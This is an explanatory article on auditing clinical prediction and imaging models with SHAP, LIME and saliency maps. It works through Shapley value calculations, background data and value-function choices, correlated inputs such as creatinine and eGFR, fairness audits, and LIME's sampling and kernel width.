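# Auditing clinical AI models with SHAP, LIME and saliency maps

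## What these audits are asked to show

SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are methods for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. Each estimates how much the model's inputs, such as laboratory values or patches of an X-ray, contributed to the result. Many clinical models return a risk or a diagnosis without showing how they calculated it. Developers, hospitals and researchers therefore use these methods to audit such models, checking whether a model relies on signs of disease or on accidental patterns in its training data.

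A clinical prediction model takes in data about one patient and outputs a number, usually the probability of some event. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies of models that predict patient outcomes after surgery. Nearly all the studies used structured tables, most often of demographics, existing illnesses, medical history, laboratory results and details of the procedure. The outputs included the risk of death, infection and kidney injury. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* describes a model for recognising sepsis when patients arrive. Its most influential inputs included age, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate and procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection.

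An image classifier takes in the pixels of a scan and produces a label, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or a score, such as an 82% likelihood of malignancy. Software has usually resized the scan and standardised its brightness first, so the model works on a processed version of what the radiologist sees.

An attribution is the number that an explanation method gives to one input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, write the model as a function f of the inputs x₁ to x_q, and the explanation as a matching list of scores e₁ to e_q. A global explanation has one list for the whole model, so age has the same importance score for every patient. A local explanation has a list for each patient, so age may raise one patient's predicted risk and barely affect the next patient's. Auditors often build a global ranking by averaging local scores over many patients,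 which can give a low rank to an input that strongly affects the predictions for a few of them.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between one patient's prediction and an average prediction and divides it among the inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple surrogate model that approximates the complex one near a single case. A saliency map, or heat map, is laid over an image to mark the pixels or regions credited with a classifier's output. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for producing one. All three give post hoc explanations, meaning that they are applied after training and do not change the model.

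### How widely researchers use them

The use of explanation methods depends heavily on the field. Dong and colleagues found explanations in 56 of the 190 surgical studies they reviewed, and 26 of those 56 used SHAP. Three other reviews, all from 2026, made the same kind of count. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues) covered sepsis in intensive care, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covered kidney disease, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covered brain tumors.

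| What the models predict or classify | Studies reviewed | Studies reporting an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of intensive-care sepsis | 75 | 64 (85%) |
| Outcomes after surgery | 190 | 56 (29%) |
| Brain tumours on MRI | 213 | 40 (19%) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 (9%) |

The spread may be partly due to search dates, since the surgical search stopped in June 2023 and the sepsis search ran to April 2026. The type of model probably also contributes. Most of the sepsis studies chose boosted decision trees using tabular data, which Mazza and colleagues note are easy to combine with SHAP.

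Two further reviews show which tools are used with which data. They included only studies that dealt with explainability, so they cannot show how common explanations are in medical AI overall. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) covered 36 studies and found SHAP in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Heat maps were dominant for images, and SHAP and LIME for records. The larger review, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), covered 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 used only post hoc methods, including 163 that relied chiefly on visual ones such as heat maps and 111 that relied chiefly on feature scores such as SHAP. SHAP is also used with scans, where it can score numerical measurements that software has extracted from the image. Grad-CAM outnumbered SHAP by 19 studies to 3 in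 mammography, but SHAP led by 50 to 29 in CT.

### Stability, faithfulness, plausibility and shortcuts

Three qualities of an explanation recur in any audit. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone reruns it or changes something irrelevant. Faithfulness is how well it matches what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician would expect. Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithfulness from plausibility and argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) adopts their account.

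A fourth term, "shortcut", means a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Some classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, have learned to respond to the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition.

Three imaginary heat maps for a classifier of that kind illustrate the differences between plausibility, faithfulness and stability. The first marks the edge of the collapsed lung, where a radiologist would look, but the highlight moves to the shoulder on a rerun. That map is plausible, but neither faithful nor stable. The second traces the outline of the ribs on every run and for every patient, so it is stable, but neither plausible nor faithful. The third marks the drain, which is faithful to the classifier but not plausible to a radiologist. It may also be unstable. If brightening the image slightly makes the classifier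 respond to a printed side marker instead of the drain, a faithful map must change too, so an explanation can be unstable because it accurately reflects an unstable model.

The main concern is a map that is plausible but unfaithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, points out that nobody can distinguish such a map by eye from one that is both plausible and faithful. Published work nonetheless conflates plausibility with faithfulness. *BrainFusionNet* (2026), a study of brain-tumour detection, defines a correct explanation as one that highlights tumour regions in line with expert knowledge. Under that definition, a map that highlights the tumour is correct even if it is unfaithful to the model, while a map that faithfully shows the model using a shortcut is incorrect.

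### Four claims

People commission audits to support quite different statements, and each statement needs its own evidence.

1. The model uses input X. The evidence is a change in the model's output when someone changes X and holds the other inputs still.
2. The model does not use input Y. This needs an output that stays put under every realistic change to Y, alone and together with other inputs, across the kinds of patient the model will serve.
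3. The model's reasons agree with medical knowledge. "Reasons" is shorthand for the inputs and patterns that drive the output, and an auditor needs a faithful explanation of them, a clinical expectation fixed in advance, and knowledge of how the credited inputs relate to the disease.
4. This particular prediction is right. Only the patient's outcome or a reference test can settle that, and until then the best guide is the model's measured accuracy on similar patients.

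Different people tend to want different explanations from an audit. In Haufe and colleagues' examples, a developer wants the full set of inputs the model uses, so they can drop the rest. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects the output. A physician wants assurance that the model does not rely on confounded inputs with no biological relevance. They argue that no single explanation answers all three questions and that most attribution methods address only the developer's.

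Even that question is ambiguous, because "uses" has two meanings. Suppose a disease is associated with raised blood pressure but not with age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to remove that baseline. Age then improves the prediction, although by itself it carries no information about the disease. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor and give an arithmetic example. Let y be the quantity to predict and x₂ a nuisance variable unrelated to it. The model receives x₂ and x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model adds the two inputs and recovers y exactly.

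Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output, so the model uses x₂ in the computational sense. But among real patients, x₁ changes whenever x₂ does, and the output is unrelated to x₂. SHAP, LIME and the common gradient-based methods can all assign importance to such an input. If age is such an input, a clinician who sees it ranked highly might conclude that the model treats age as a risk factor, or reject a sound model because of it.

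To show that a model ignores an input is harder still, and a SHAP value of zero does not do it. SHAP values have to satisfy a sum rule, called completeness:

e₁ + … + e_q = f(x) − average of f over the background data,

where the background data are a set of reference patients. Imagine a model with one input, blood potassium, and a U-shaped risk: low near the normal level and rising on either side. Say the average predicted risk in the background data is 6%. A patient with somewhat low potassium and a predicted risk of exactly 6% gets an attribution of zero, although a small change in potassium would move the prediction. A patient with very low potassium and a predicted risk of 10% gets plus four percentage points, and yet raising the potassium towards normal would lower the risk. Zero did not mean "no effect", and a positive value did not mean "more of this raises the risk".

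In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general theorem, which covers methods, including SHAP, that obey the sum rule and a second rule called linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. When the model is as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user who sees only these attributions cannot count on beating random guessing about how the output responds to an input near the case being explained. This is a worst-case result, and SHAP values can still be informative, as they are for a linear model. But the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets, and they cite a published clinical-trial analysis that made the mistake of treating Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility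 criteria had no effect on survival. They recommend making the question precise, then querying the model many times to see what it does.

Medical papers are most casual when they claim that a model agrees with medical knowledge. *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), a study of malaria detection, says Grad-CAM "validates" that a model is learning clinically relevant features. A heat map on the right spot is consistent with that but does not establish it. Haufe and colleagues note that experts can also reject a correct explanation, because the model may be using a real statistical pattern that medicine has not yet described. The emergency-department sepsis study is more careful. Its SHAP ranking matched clinical expectations and largely matched the ranking from a second, inherently interpretable model, but the study still warns that these matches do not rule out artifacts of the algorithms.

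They also warned against causal readings, and none of the four statements covers claims of cause. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder disease, describes a study in which SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium as an important predictor. The abnormality was present in 87.7% of patients with the gangrenous form and 48.1% of the others, but it may reflect how ill the patients already were, what treatment they had received or when they had the blood test.

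Audits are also asked to show whether a single prediction can be trusted. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 with the example of a model that predicts flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and they wrote that a doctor can use this to make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction. A doctor may well spot a silly prediction this way, but can't confirm that a sensible one is correct, because two patients with the same recorded symptoms get the same prediction and the same explanation even if one has flu and the other has a cold. Evidence of accuracy has to come from patients whose outcomes are known, and it is scarcer than explanations. Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 64 offered explanations, 27 reported external validation (a test on patients from a hospital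 that supplied no training data) and three had any prospective evaluation.

### How often anyone checks the explanations

Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 193 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies validated their explanations in some way, while 178 reported no validation. The most common check, used in 104 studies, was asking doctors or other users, which measures plausibility. Another 74 studies mixed several approaches. Ten relied on quantitative metrics, most of which score the model's predictions, not the explanation. Eight compared the explanation with established clinical or biological knowledge. Validation was more common in mammography and ultrasound studies (over 70%) than in CT and MRI studies (under half).

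Cardiology looks similar. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) summarises a 2024 review of 213 studies, which found that 43% did not validate their explanations, 37% only compared them with the literature, and 11% involved clinical experts. The surgical review gives no such count. In radiology, an older tally covering 2016 to January 2021 found 179 studies with explanations, only one of which used a formal measure of explanation quality. In many of the more recent imaging studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues discuss, researchers still judged heat maps by eye or on a few clinicians' remarks, without systematically testing stability or faithfulness.

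## Computing SHAP values for a model of patient records

Anyone checking a SHAP explanation needs to know how it was calculated. Two correct calculations for the same model and patient can give different numbers if their settings differ, and several of these settings have defaults in the software.

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players whose contributions depend on who else has joined. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the increase in proceeds they bring, averaged over every possible order of joining. In a clinical model, the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and a baseline.

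Game theorists call a group of players a coalition. Write v(S) for the model's output when it has only the inputs in coalition S. The rule that supplies v(S) is the value function. For a model with d inputs, input i gets the Shapley value

e_i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins S.

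Only this formula has all four of the following properties, which game theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs). This is the sum rule, or completeness.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two games, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

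Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote two game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient". Additivity suits models that add up separate effects, but if a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, SHAP assigns every input an equal share of the prediction, however extreme its value.

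Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They considered explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, a class that includes LIME's. They proved that, within this class, only Shapley values combine the sum rule, zero credit for missing inputs, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, that input's value cannot fall. The proof shows how to divide a given v among the inputs, but not which v to use.

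That choice is unavoidable because a trained model needs a value for every input, so nobody can simply leave lactate out. One older method retrained the model on every subset of the inputs. SHAP keeps the one trained model and, in its most common form, fills the gaps from background data:

1. Pick the patient and a set of background patients.
2. For one coalition, keep the patient's own values for the inputs in it and copy the rest from a background patient. Run the model on this composite record.
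3. Repeat with every background patient and average the outputs. The average is v(S).
4. Do the same for the other coalitions and put the results into the Shapley formula.

### A sepsis model with two inputs

Suppose a sepsis model has two yes-or-no inputs, high lactate and hypotension (low blood pressure), and gives these risks:

| | No hypotension | Hypotension |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
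| High lactate | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A patient with high lactate and hypotension has a predicted risk of 0.60. The background is a single healthy patient with neither, whose predicted risk is 0.10. Adding high lactate first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. Adding it after hypotension raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 0.40. Its SHAP value is the average of these increases, 0.30. Hypotension increases the risk by 0.10 when added first and by 0.30 when added second, so its SHAP value is 0.20. The two SHAP values sum to 0.50, the difference between the two patients' predicted risks.

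When we compare the same patient with someone who is hypotensive but has normal lactate, hypotension gets 0 and lactate gets the whole difference of 0.40. Hypotension gets 0 only because both patients are hypotensive, so copying blood pressure from one to the other doesn't change the prediction. Removing the patient's hypotension would still cut the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.30.

With a larger background, each feature's SHAP value is the average of its values computed against each background patient. If half the background patients are healthy and half are hypotensive, lactate gets 0.35, hypotension gets 0.10, and the baseline is 0.15. An auditor who draws the background from intensive care, where low blood pressure is common, will tend to get a smaller value for hypotension than one who draws it from the whole hospital. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why this patient's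 risk is higher than that of other intensive-care patients, and the second why it is higher than that of hospital patients in general.

### Estimating the values when there are many inputs

A model with d inputs has 2^d coalitions, so 20 inputs give 1,048,576. With 100 background patients, an exact calculation then needs more than 100 million runs of the model to explain one prediction. Software avoids this by sampling the coalitions or by using the structure of the model.

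KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples the coalitions and works with any model. It computes v(S) for each coalition in the sample and then fits a linear regression. Each coalition is a row, each input is a column containing 1 if the coalition includes it and 0 if not, and v(S) is the outcome to fit. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition and gives each one the weight

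w(S) = (d − 1) ÷ [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five gets 1/700. Small coalitions show what an input does almost on its own, and large ones show what the model loses without it. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to obey the sum rule exactly.

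By default, the SHAP package samples 2,048 coalitions plus two for each input, according to its documentation. For 20 inputs, that is 2,088 coalitions, about 0.2% of the total. Because the coalitions are sampled, a rerun can produce different values. Sampling is also slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions from a credit dataset with ten inputs, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows.

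Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP in the Python package has by default selected only the top ten inputs for each explanation. For a model with 40 inputs, at least 30 SHAP values are then zero for every patient, regardless of how the model uses those inputs. An auditor could easily mistake one of these zeros for evidence that the model ignores an input.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees, such as the boosted trees common in sepsis research. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Where a tree splits on an input in the coalition S, TreeSHAP follows the patient's branch. Where it splits on an absent input, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. The weighted average of the leaf values is v(S).

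Doing this one coalition at a time takes time proportional to T × L × 2^d, for T trees with up to L leaves each. TreeSHAP handles all the coalitions together, keeping track of the proportion of coalitions of each size that reach each part of the tree. It tracks each size separately because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. This reduces the time to one proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, with 100 inputs.

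TreeSHAP always gives the same values for the same model, patient and settings because it does not sample coalitions. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared it with sampling methods on a kidney-disease model with 333 inputs. They estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to get comparably precise values for the dataset's 10,745 visits.

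### Probability or log-odds

SHAP values have the same units as the model output they explain, and these units differ between common models. According to the SHAP documentation, the values for an XGBoost classifier, a kind of boosted tree model, are in log-odds by default. The log-odds of a risk p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The values for a scikit-learn random forest are in probability.

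In the sepsis example with the healthy reference, the SHAP values of 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for hypotension on the probability scale become 1.57 and 1.03 in log-odds. The log-odds values add up to 2.60, the increase from −2.20 (a risk of 0.10) to 0.41 (a risk of 0.60).

A SHAP value in log-odds has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. An increase of 1 raises a risk from 1% to 2.7%, but from 50% to 73%. To get a probability, an auditor has to add all the SHAP values to the baseline and convert the total. The baseline is itself an average of log-odds, so converting it may not give the average risk. If two background patients have risks of 10% and 50%, their average risk is 30%, but their average log-odds converts to 25%.

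Clinicians generally find percentage points easier to read. The package can produce them for XGBoost, but only if the auditor supplies background data and uses the interventional value function, which fills in absent inputs with values from those data.

The same software can also explain a model's error on each patient. In a 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data to imitate a software fault. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the room inputs changed as soon as the swap began. The method also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, in which a temporary problem with the electronic records had corrupted the input for general anaesthesia.

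### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the baseline and adds a bar for each input, rightward if the input raises the output and leftward if it lowers it, ending at the patient's prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, show one for a random forest that predicts heart disease. In their example, the type of chest pain lowered the patient's prediction by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. All the values summed to −0.19. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe this as a risk about 36% lower than average, which implies an average of about 53% and a prediction of about 34%. The bars are in percentage points, so a bar of −0.15 lowers the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, not by 15%.

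A summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, shows SHAP values for many patients. Each input has a row, and each patient has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the input was high or low. Rows are ordered by average absolute SHAP value, with the largest first. Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 example is a model of 20-year mortality, trained on 9,932 participants in a US health survey. Age ranked first, while systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority with high readings, who appear as a long tail of dots to the right.

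A dependence plot shows each person as a dot, with the recorded value of one input on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the mortality model, people with the same high blood pressure had different SHAP values for it, and colouring the dots by age showed that this was because a high reading added more to the predicted risk of younger people. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP to show how an input relates to risk in general. They prefer the partial dependence plot, which fixes the input at one value for everybody, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. This produces a clean line, but the averaging hides the difference between young and old that the dependence plot shows.

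TreeSHAP can also separate such joint effects into what Lundberg and colleagues call interaction values. In the sepsis model, lactate alone adds 0.20 to the healthy baseline and hypotension alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and ordinary SHAP values split it equally between the two inputs, for totals of 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for hypotension.

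### Correlated inputs: creatinine and eGFR

Copying inputs from a background patient can produce unrealistic records when the inputs are related. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and laboratories use it to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter. A composite record may pair one patient's high creatinine with another's healthy eGFR, a combination no real patient would have.

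The alternative is to average only over realistic patients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two rules side by side:

- Interventional: v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest come from the background data, whether or not they fit together.
- Conditional, or observational: v(S) is the average output among patients who have the same values as this patient for the inputs in S.

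The two rules always agree only if the inputs are independent, which patient records almost never are.

To see how far apart they can be, imagine a model with two flags, one for high creatinine and one for low eGFR. The flags always agree, and each is present in half of patients. The model outputs 1 exactly when the creatinine flag is on and never reads the eGFR flag. For a patient with both flags, the two rules give these values of v:

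| Inputs in the coalition | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Creatinine flag only | 1 | 1 |
| eGFR flag only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional rule, the creatinine flag adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and the eGFR flag adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, the first flag to join adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, because knowing either flag reveals the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each flag a SHAP value of 0.25.

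So the conditional rule gives credit to an input that the model never reads. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to v, and the conditional v changes when the eGFR flag is added. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to argue that the conditional rule is wrong for explaining a model. A model's inputs cause its output in the sense that changing the number in a field may change what the program returns. The interventional rule measures that effect by setting some fields and letting the others vary as they usually do. It requires no theory of how creatinine and eGFR affect each other in the body.

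Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional rule but found it hard to compute. They approximated it by assuming that the inputs were independent, which in practice gives the interventional rule. Janzing and colleagues held that the approximation was the correct rule, and worried that other researchers would "improve" it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the question. In the first of two test cases, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and replaced the top-ranked inputs with their averages one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking spread credit to inputs that had little or no effect on the model's output.

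The second case, from biology, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to the dropped ones. But interventional values gave similar results when applied to a different regression that spreads its weight over correlated genes. That regression took seconds to train, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

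An audit of a clinical model is usually closer to the loan case, and Chen and colleagues favour interventional values for explaining the model itself. Kumar and colleagues are more wary of them, because they depend on the model's output for composite records unlike anything in its training data. If a model uses height, weight and body mass index, many composites will have a body mass index that contradicts the other two, and the model's arbitrary output for those composites will affect the explanation.

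Conditional values require an estimate of how the inputs vary together, with a separate distribution for every coalition. They also depend on which inputs the auditor includes in the analysis, even when the model stays the same. In the kidney example, creatinine gets 0.5 if it is the only input included, 0.25 if eGFR is added, and about 0.17 if a third flag that always agrees with them is also added.

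The training-count version of TreeSHAP fits neither rule exactly. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but a tree holds no information about inputs it never splits on, so if the model in the kidney example were a tree, this version would give the eGFR flag a SHAP value of 0.

SHAP's split of credit between creatinine and eGFR is fixed for a given model and value function, but which of the two interchangeable inputs the model came to rely on can be arbitrary. Retraining might produce a model that uses only the eGFR flag, with identical predictions and the interventional values reversed. Clinical writers often describe this problem more loosely. For example, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that SHAP can distribute credit arbitrarily between the two inputs. If the audit is about kidney function in general,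 it is safer to add the two values together, which gives 0.5 under both rules.

### Does the model use a protected attribute?

The choice of rule matters most when an audit concerns race, sex or another protected attribute. The arithmetic of the kidney example stays the same if the flag the model uses is an insurance code and the flag it does not use is membership of a protected group. In this version, everyone in the group has the code and nobody else does.

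An auditor who computes interventional SHAP values finds a value of 0 for group membership and can truthfully report that the model does not use it, even though the model outputs 1 for every member of the group and 0 for everyone else. An auditor who computes conditional values finds 0.25 for group membership and may report that the model depends on it. The first auditor measured whether the model uses the attribute, and the second measured whether the model's output varies with it.

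Deleting the attribute from the model's inputs stops the model from reading it, but the predictions can still depend on it through correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues show how conditional SHAP values could reveal this dependence. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index therefore got no interventional credit. When they included it in the conditional analysis, it received credit because it correlates with the other inputs, and the values of those inputs shrank. They note that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with the excluded attribute, can also reveal the dependence.

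A conditional value above zero does not prove unfair treatment. If one group is older on average, a model that uses age for good medical reasons will produce outputs that correlate with group membership. There is also no single correct amount. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function will reach different figures if only one of them counts a perfectly correlated input separately. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of value for the same audit on four prediction tasks from US census data. This is a sensible precaution when the results might decide whether a hospital may use a model.

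Model builders can also manipulate interventional values. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic records but behaved differently on the composite records that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor who did not build the model should consider this possibility.

### What the auditor must record

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a study should report its assumptions along with its ranking. To reproduce SHAP values, another person needs to know at least the background data, value function, output scale, estimator and sample budget.

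The background data need the most detail, including who the patients were, how many there were and how the auditor selected them. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows for TreeSHAP's interventional mode. For KernelSHAP, it suggests condensing a large dataset with k-means, which replaces many patients with a few representative ones. Hwang and colleagues caution that condensing the background changes the quantity being estimated, so the resulting values may be stable but still differ sharply from those for the full data. If the auditor supplies no background, the R package kernelshap, from the software group ModelOriented, draws 200 random rows from the patients whose predictions it is explaining, if there are enough. An audit of patients flagged as high-risk would then compare them with one another.

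The value function can also change without a decision by the auditor. The Python package's TreeSHAP uses the interventional rule if it receives background data and the training counts if it does not, while shapiq, another package, starts from the training counts. "We used TreeSHAP" is therefore an incomplete description. For an imaginary sepsis audit, a sufficient record might read:

| Choice | Entry |
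|---|---|
| Background data | 500 adults, drawn at random from all emergency admissions in 2025; file and random seed saved |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Output scale | Probability of sepsis within 24 hours; baseline 0.06 |
| Estimator | TreeSHAP, Python package, with version number |
| Sample budget | All 500 background rows; no sampling of coalitions |

With KernelSHAP, the last entry would give the number of coalitions and the limit on how many inputs could receive credit. The version number matters because release 0.47 changed both that limit and how TreeSHAP chooses its value function, so the same code can give different explanations after an update.

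## Computing a LIME explanation

To explain a complex model's output for one case, LIME runs the model on altered versions of that case and fits a surrogate model to the outputs. The surrogate is usually a linear regression with a handful of inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the method. KernelSHAP fits a very similar regression but weights the altered versions differently.

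LIME works as follows:

1. Break the case into parts that a person can understand, such as ranges of laboratory values, words in a clinical note or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by changing or hiding parts at random. For each copy, record a 1 for every part that matches the original and a 0 for every part that doesn't.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
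5. Fit a linear regression to the weighted copies, with the 1s and 0s as inputs and the model's outputs as the outcome.
6. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the part tends to raise the output in this neighbourhood.

In symbols, f is the model, x the case, z an altered copy and z′ the copy's list of 1s and 0s. LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = sum over copies of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]².

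L is the weighted squared error, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for surrogates with up to K inputs and to infinity for larger ones, so the user limits the length of the explanation by choosing K. Finding the best K inputs exactly is impractical, so they selected K inputs with lasso and then refitted the coefficients by least squares.

The function that supplies the weights is the kernel:

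π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

### Bins for patient records

By default, the Python package LIME divides each continuous input into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The regression has one column per input, containing a 1 if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the patient's. The explanation therefore gives a coefficient for a range, such as "potassium between 3.5 and 4.5", rather than for potassium itself.

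*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the package makes the copies. For each input, LIME picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. It samples each input independently, so a copy can combine a high creatinine with a healthy eGFR, as SHAP's composite records can. LIME's copies are often less realistic than SHAP's, because KernelSHAP takes all the missing values in a record from the same background patient.

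Binning also discards information. Two patients whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them very different risks. If the top quartile of creatinine starts at 1.3 mg/dL, values of 1.4 and 8 fall in the same bin. An auditor can set custom bins at clinical thresholds or turn binning off. With binning off, the package by default draws values around the average patient rather than the patient whose prediction it is explaining, so an unusual patient may have few copies nearby.

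### Superpixels for images

Changing one pixel rarely affects a classifier, so LIME works with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure. The quickshift algorithm divides the image into patches, often about 100. LIME then makes 1,000 copies of the image, and in each copy it hides each patch with a probability of one half by filling it with the patch's average colour. After the regression, LIME usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

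The fill matters because a patch that already has a nearly uniform colour hardly changes when LIME hides it. Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas imply that such a patch, for example a smooth white area of fluid in a chest X-ray, can score near zero even if it is important to the prediction. Filling patches with black or another fixed colour avoids that problem, but creates images even less like the training data.

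Patch borders also affect the scores. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a simple detector that outputs 1 only when a complete shape is visible. If the whole shape lay in one patch, that patch scored about 1. If the shape was spread over p patches, each scored about 1/2^(p−1), or 0.125 for four patches. If a model detects a lesion only when all of it is visible, LIME could therefore give each part of a large lesion a lower score than a small chest drain that fits inside one patch.

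No set of patches can explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. A radiology model that responds to the overall exposure of the film would be just as hard to explain this way.

### Kernel width: a potassium example

Suppose a model's predicted risk depends on potassium as follows, with all other inputs held at one patient's values:

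| Potassium (mmol/L) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The patient's potassium is 4.0 mmol/L. A line fit with equal weights to the three nearest points (3.5, 4.0 and 4.5) slopes up by 0.05 per mmol/L, so more potassium appears to raise the risk. A line fit to all seven points slopes down by about 0.086 per mmol/L, so more potassium appears to lower it. The sign of the slope depends on how wide a range of potassium values the auditor includes.

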